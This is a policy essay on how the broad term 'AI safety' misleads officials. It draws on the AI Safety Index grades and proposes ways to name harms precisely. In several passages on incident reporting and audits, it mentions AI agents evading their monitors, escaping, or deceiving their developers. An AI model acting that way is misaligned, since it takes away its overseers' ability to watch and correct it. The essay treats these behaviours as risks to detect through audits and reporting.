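The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent every company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew about. They could decide how much each indicator mattered within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade, so existential safety counts for a sixth of the total.

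| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic's overall score was 2.66, a C+, which was the highest overall grade of any company. Its grade for existential safety was a D+, which is worth less than 1.7 points. If it had scored zero for existential safety, its overall score would have fallen by less than 0.29, to about 2.4, which is still a C+ because that grade starts at 2.3. Someone who saw only the overall grade could not tell whether Anthropic had made some preparation for a loss of control or none.

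The two grades can also move separately from one edition to the next. In the winter 2025 edition, no company got above a D for existential safety and Meta got an F, as The Independent reported. Meta has since risen from D to D+ overall and from sixth place to fourth, but it still has an F for existential safety. OpenAI fell from C+ to C overall while its grade for existential safety rose to D+. An official who followed only overall grades might have thought that Meta had become better prepared for extreme risks and OpenAI less prepared. These changes are small, and the institute had added one expert to the panel and two indicators on current harms, so the changes may not reflect anything the companies did.

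The separate grade can mislead people too. It is based on a company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its published research and its support for outside researchers. These indicators measure effort and preparation, so a company could earn a better grade while building something more dangerous. Some of the experts thought this was happening. They described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and risking an irreversible loss of control. Yet the two companies had the highest grades for existential safety, and both grades had improved since the winter. Even with a narrow measure, an official could therefore wrongly conclude from a company's increased safety work that the danger had fallen.

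The Future of Life Institute has an interest in these results because it campaigns to reduce extreme risks as well as doing research, and low grades for existential safety support its case for stricter rules. In a two-page summary of the index, it says it wants to create reputational pressure on companies and help policymakers distinguish genuine safety measures from empty commitments. The institute also chose the experts, who include Krueger and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on keeping advanced AI under human control. Two indicators give companies credit for completing the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled.

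These choices could make companies that disagree with the institute look worse. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models. But it also had no published safety framework, which is a serious omission because it cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

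### Have officials made this mistake?

Journalists mostly noticed the separate grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that existential safety was the industry's weakest category. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

By contrast, Krishan (2026) began *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world". That is a much stronger claim than the C+ the experts had given its practices. Krishan wanted to contrast the ranking with Anthropic's military work, and he also mentioned the industry's poor results on existential safety, so he wasn't offering reassurance. But a busy legislator might remember the phrase without the D+.

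None of this shows that a minister or legislator has drawn the faulty inference. The argument so far rests on arithmetic, test results from 2024 and one journalist's opening line. Direct evidence might be a committee report that cites a general safety score as a reason to relax rules on catastrophic risk. Researchers could also test for the inference by showing some legislative staff the average score across the ten harms and others all ten scores, then asking both groups whether control of advanced systems had improved.

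Some recent decisions suggest that officials can look past a general reputation for safety. Anthropic already had the best marks in the winter edition, but in June 2026 the US government restricted access to the company's most capable models because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. It lifted the restriction on 30 June. In Congress, the Great American AI Act had its own definition of catastrophic risk. But the people who write such orders and bills are specialists or are advised by them. The faulty inference is more likely to affect a legislator who has to vote on many other subjects in the same week.

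Broad measures don't always reassure policymakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the even wider heading of responsible AI, found that progress had been uneven and was not keeping pace with deployment.

### The opposite mistake

The narrow definition can lead to a different mistake. Suppose an official announces that a model has passed its safety tests, meaning that it poses no catastrophic risk. A head teacher takes this to mean that the model is safe in the ordinary sense and gives it to a class of twelve-year-olds. The official and the head teacher mean different things by "safe", whereas the legislator's mistake was to draw a conclusion about one harm from news about many.

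Government checks on new models could encourage this mistake. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Someone could easily conclude that the government had found it safe. But officials can learn whether a model can break into a computer network and still know very little about how it will respond to a lonely teenager.

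One expert on the AI Safety Index panel criticised the companies' "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and called the prevailing focus out of touch with real risks, including death. The index refers to a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time before his death. It also mentions a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would not have been designed to find either problem.

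The companies' grades also show that preparation for catastrophe does not reliably predict performance on current harms. Meta has published a safety framework for severe risks and got a C− for it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, but both got better grades than Meta on current harms. But the three companies with the best grades for existential safety also have the best grades for current harms. An official who used one grade to predict the other would often be right, which would make the exceptions easier to miss.

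Patients face harms that testing a model for catastrophic capabilities would not reveal. François and colleagues describe speech-to-text tools that doctors use to record consultations. Researchers found that these tools had inserted racial comments, violent language and imaginary treatments into medical records. A tool that invents a course of antibiotics may endanger a patient even if it can't help anyone build a weapon. François and colleagues add that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model. A hospital would therefore have to test the tool with its own microphones, staff and records, even if the model had passed all of the developer's tests.

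Discrim-Eval tests whether a model's decisions about imaginary people, such as whether to approve a loan, change with their age, gender or race. In Ren and colleagues' study, scores on it rose only weakly with capability, so a bank could not have assumed that a more capable model would treat its customers more equally. A model's passing a test for cyberattacks would have given the bank even less reason to assume this.

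Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundaries influence whom politicians consult. If they are right, the narrow meaning may also affect who is there to correct the official. A minister who invites only catastrophe specialists to a meeting on AI safety may hear nothing about the medical records, even if the specialists are right about every risk they discuss.

Officials have more chances to discover this mistake than to discover the faulty inference about extinction. Patients can complain about false records, rejected borrowers can sue, and many countries already regulate medicine and lending without relying on any definition of AI safety. People who wrongly believe that control of advanced systems has improved may get no clear warning before a disaster. But people usually complain or sue only after someone has been hurt, which is too late if that person has died.

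## Proposals that keep a broad alliance and precise terms

The legislator who thinks extinction risk has fallen and the head teacher who thinks a model is fit for children both had to guess what someone else meant by "safe". A shared definition would prevent this, but no one can make everyone adopt one. People can still choose their label, priorities and allies separately. Four proposals rely on this to make language about AI more precise without losing allies who worry about other harms.

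### Name the harm

Aguirre's proposal is the simplest. He told Albergotti, "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have," and gave deepfakes and open-source foundation models as examples. Anyone can do this without waiting for the field to agree on a definition. It also prevents the faulty inference about extinction, because a minister who announces that sexual deepfakes have become rarer gives nobody a reason to think that extinction is less likely.

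His second example shows that naming a concern is harder than it sounds. An open-source model is a technology that people fear for different reasons. One person may expect a terrorist to strip out its safeguards, while another expects criminals to use it for fraud. If both say they are worried about open-source models, they are again using one term for different concerns, though on a smaller scale. To be precise, each would have to say who might do what to whom.

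The main drawback is the loss of a general word. A government institute needs a name, and a list of harms would soon be out of date. A funder that supported only work on named harms would neglect those that nobody has noticed yet. Aguirre's own institute keeps the general word in the title of its AI Safety Index, which is a reasonable compromise as long as people read the separate grades.

Aguirre also guessed in March 2024 that the word "safety" already covered nearly as much as it could and that people would soon turn to other adjectives. Within 15 months, the British and American institutes had both dropped the word from their names. But the British replacement, "security", still covers many different dangers, so the change brought little of the precision he wanted.

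### Keep two names

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, kept "AI safety" for the wider field and used "existential safety" for the prevention of human extinction. Critch explained why in a podcast interview that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. People who feared extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism, and he had often heard them say that self-driving car navigation wasn't really AI safety, which would confuse anyone working to stop the cars from crashing.

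He wasn't sure the euphemism had been a mistake, because before 2018 computer scientists found it hard to discuss any bad outcomes of their work. But to show what it had hidden, he suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from start to finish as someone who thinks existential risk is ridiculous. Such a reader can take it as a sensible paper about robots that knock over vases.

Existential safety extends beyond what people ordinarily call safety. Critch thinks "safety" usually means preventing acute harms, such as car crashes, that happen at a particular time and place. But humanity might destroy itself over several years through the combined effects of many companies' systems. People usually call the principles that stop many agents from ruining things for each other "ethics". Critch and Krueger therefore expected that fairness, accountability and transparency, which many people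 wouldn't count as safety, could become matters of existential safety once AI had far more influence. They also warned that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. Using separate names for safety and existential safety helps people ask whether a result in one field carries over to the other.

Using "existential" sacrifices the respectability that the broad term was meant to win. Critch expected ARCHES to be hard to read for anyone unwilling to think about extinction. The new term also leaves a gap between everyday harms and extinction, where a pathogen that killed a million people would fall. Nor is it fully precise, since Critch uses "existential risk" for extinction only, whereas Bostrom, who largely introduced the term, also includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently fails to flourish.

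Krueger's later account suggests that only careful writers kept to the distinction. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" as a term for technical work on existential risk. The longer name did let Yarin Gal say which field he belonged to. But Krueger says that in everyday use "AI safety" has since gone back to its narrow meaning, the habit Critch had complained about. Krueger himself writes "AI x-safety" when he wants to avoid confusion.

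Colleagues probably drop any qualifier they don't need when they talk to each other. A law or grant agreement can define both terms and bind everyone to those definitions, so the proposal should work better there than in conversation.

### Agree on the policy and leave out the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1995) described how people who disagree about fundamental principles can still settle a case. They explain their decision no more abstractly than the case requires, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, three judges might agree that a landlord must give a tenant a month's notice, one because she values stable homes, another because he wants predictable contracts, and the third because courts have always required it. They can write the judgment without agreeing on the purpose of property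 law. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI researchers who emphasise near-term concerns and those who emphasise long-term ones. They want the two groups to cooperate on selected policies while each keeps its own view of what matters most. They worry that a divided research community will lose influence over policy. Policymakers who hear one group dismiss the other could use the dispute as an excuse to ignore both.

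The two groups know that they disagree, unlike the members of a conflationary alliance, and they write the policy precisely enough that their disagreement doesn't matter.

For example, both groups could support a duty to report serious AI incidents to a public agency. A specialist in bias wants a record of wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and a specialist in loss of control wants a record of agents that evaded their monitors. They may not agree on what "serious" means. Following Sunstein, they would stop debating the word and list the events that a company must report, including a wrongful arrest and an agent's unauthorised entry into another company's computers. Each group would then get the records it wants without having to accept the other's view of the future.

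The method fails when one group can gain only if the other loses. The Great American AI Act created this kind of conflict because it offered audits of frontier developers in return for preemption of state laws. If a union depends on a state law that the deal would remove, the groups have to decide how much protection for workers to give up for a reduction in catastrophic risk, a question they had agreed to cooperate in order to avoid.

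Stix and Maas accept that even successful agreements can be brittle and may serve only as a stopgap. After two years, the agency might have 400 reports of wrongful arrests and three of escaped agents. If it then lost half its budget, the two groups would have to argue about which investigators to keep, and their old agreement would not help them decide.

### Build separate organisations

Leicht wants people who fear catastrophe to found organisations that differ in their politics, subjects and methods. One might make a Christian conservative case for protecting creation, and another a left-wing case against the power of technology companies. A third might report only what leading scientists agree on and leave protests to others. He thinks the differences have to be real and that safety organisations should sometimes oppose each other's bills in public.

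Leicht is trying to prevent one group's political failure from damaging all the others in its movement, which happens when outsiders see the movement as uniform. Some safety organisations gambled on passing California's SB 1047 over the objections of an industry-friendly party establishment. When that backfired, he writes, most safety organisations suffered, including those that had taken no such risk. He contrasts this with the climate movement, where Extinction Rebellion's disruptive protests hurt some general climate groups but not those with a clear speciality.

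Suppose four organisations each have an independent 20% chance of a damaging failure this year. Each organisation's chance of being harmed is 20% if politicians can tell the four apart, but about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) if politicians treat them as one movement, because then any failure harms all of them. Being treated as one movement may also lead an organisation to drop a bold plan, since its failure would harm the other three.

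If one organisation wins a senator's trust, the other three may get a meeting too, and they would lose that benefit if they separated. Leicht recognises that a uniform movement shares benefits as well as risks, but he gives no evidence about whether benefits or risks spread more easily.

The movement may also be less uniform than it looks. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 expert interviews from 2023 and early 2024, seven experts at least partly accepted that a misaligned system might take control of the world, while two explicitly rejected the idea. The experts also disagreed about the field's mistakes. The interviewer sought a range of opinions, so the sample may exaggerate the division. Even if the division is real, Leicht's argument is about what politicians can see, and they don't see disagreements that experts express only in private.

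### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leicht's main example of money spent badly is the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most capable AI models. Leading the Future, a network of political groups whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, paid for advertisements against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic, including the network Public First, supported him, but he lost to Micah Lasher.

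The spending grew quickly, according to *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* (Transformer) and *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

| | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1.95 million | $602,208 | Transformer |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Brown and colleagues |

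Leicht writes that even $19 million for a "charismatic safety champion" could not win the seat. That figure is plausible as the total for both sides, which had reached at least $17.6 million six days before the vote. It is much too high for Bores's side alone, unless his supporters spent heavily at the end. On the day of the primary, Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, put their spending at about $10 million. The additional $3.5 million pledged by Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, would raise that to only about $13.5 million.

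Nobody can say how much difference the money made. Leicht says Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start, and prediction markets in March gave him a large lead. But Leading the Future's own poll put him at 6%, behind three other candidates, while Public First's put him at 19%, one point behind Bores. Both sides wasted their money if Lasher was always going to win, but the advertisements may have mattered a great deal if he really started at 6%.

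Leicht concludes from the Manhattan race that when a few well-known funders back a candidate, their opponents know whom to attack and can often cancel the effect for less money. He also concludes that the fight then frightens other politicians. He says congressional leaders have been encouraging members not to take a position on AI, which would hurt every group that wants a law, including those that spent nothing on the race.

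The order of events does not fit his first lesson well. Brown and colleagues report that Leading the Future attacked Bores because of his legislation, and that Anthropic's allies came to his aid afterwards. As of March, Bores's opponents had outspent his supporters by more than three to one. A greater variety of safety organisations would not have prevented that attack, though it might have kept the race from becoming a contest between investors in two AI companies.

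There is also a good case for concentrating money. A single group with $10 million can answer a $7.6 million campaign in a way that ten groups with $1 million each, backing different candidates, cannot. Leicht reports one version of this argument, that Democrats will lead on regulating technology and need unions and child safety groups to win, so safety donors should put everything behind that coalition. He replies that money does the most good earlier, when it helps a politician find a reason to care about AI that suits their own voters, and that further spending mostly makes the election more expensive. He may be right, but Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators, and they would probably have deterred more if nobody had defended him.

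Opponents can also play divided groups against each other. A company that wants weak audits could tell a Republican senator that a security-minded safety group accepts voluntary ones, then tell a Democrat that a labour-minded group doesn't mind a three-year delay. Both statements might be accurate, and the resulting law could make audits voluntary and delay them by three years. Leicht accepts this risk because he thinks that nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, and that a united movement might win a law that doesn't work. New organisations would also need experienced staff and time to earn a reputation in Washington, so a donor can't create them a month before an election.

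### A joint statement on audits

Suppose a charitable funder, a nurses' union and a group focused on human extinction want to publish a joint statement in favour of AI audits, but they have different audits in mind.

| | Funder | Nurses' union | Extinction-focused group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to audit | Companies that sell AI to hospitals | Hospitals that use AI to manage staff | Developers of the most capable models |
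| What to look for | Medical errors | Wards with too few nurses | Models that evade monitoring |
| What it won't sign | Support for a particular bill | Anything that weakens state laws | A claim that audits rule out catastrophe |

Three groups write in their first draft that "independent audits will make AI safe". All three like the sentence because each thinks it describes its own audit.

Aguirre would have them replace "safe" with the harms in the table. They would then see that they were asking for audits of different organisations by people with different skills. The funder's board might object that it had never meant to take a position on models that evade monitoring. Discussing that objection in a meeting would be awkward, but less so than a public withdrawal after a legislator had quoted the statement.

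Critch and Krueger's two names would be most useful in the funder's accounts. If the funder paid for both kinds of audit and recorded them separately, nobody could present an audit of nurses' rotas as progress against extinction risk. In the statement itself, "models that evade monitoring" is clearer than "existential", which might lead a hospital manager to stop reading.

Under Stix and Maas's approach, the drafters would look for rules that all three groups want. These rules would bar auditors from having financial ties to the organisation they inspect, give them access to its internal records, and let staff talk to them without risking their jobs. The union wants that protection for a nurse who reports a dangerous rota, and the extinction-focused group wants it for an engineer who reports a deceptive model. The drafters would also have to say that the groups take no joint view on preemption.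 Otherwise a legislator could cite the union's signature in support of a deal the union would oppose.

Leicht might ask whether the extinction-focused group should sign. If it hopes to persuade Republican senators who distrust unions, it could let another group with the same fears sign instead, while it makes a separate national security case for the same audits. Both groups could use identical wording for the rules on independence, records and staff, so that a company can't exploit differences between them. But if the same funder pays for both groups, opponents will probably find out and treat them as one organisation.

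If all three do sign, the final version might read:

> Auditors should have no financial ties to the organisations they inspect. They should see internal records and speak privately with staff, who should not lose their jobs for talking to them. In hospitals, they should look for medical errors by AI and for software that leaves wards short of nurses. At companies that develop the most capable models, they should test whether a model can evade monitoring. No audit can rule out a catastrophe. We have different reasons for wanting these audits, and we take no joint position on any bill or on whether federal rules should replace state laws.

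This version is less stirring than the first draft, and it leaves the hardest political question open. The union could still campaign against preemption the next day, and the extinction-focused group could still support preemption, without either violating what it agreed to.
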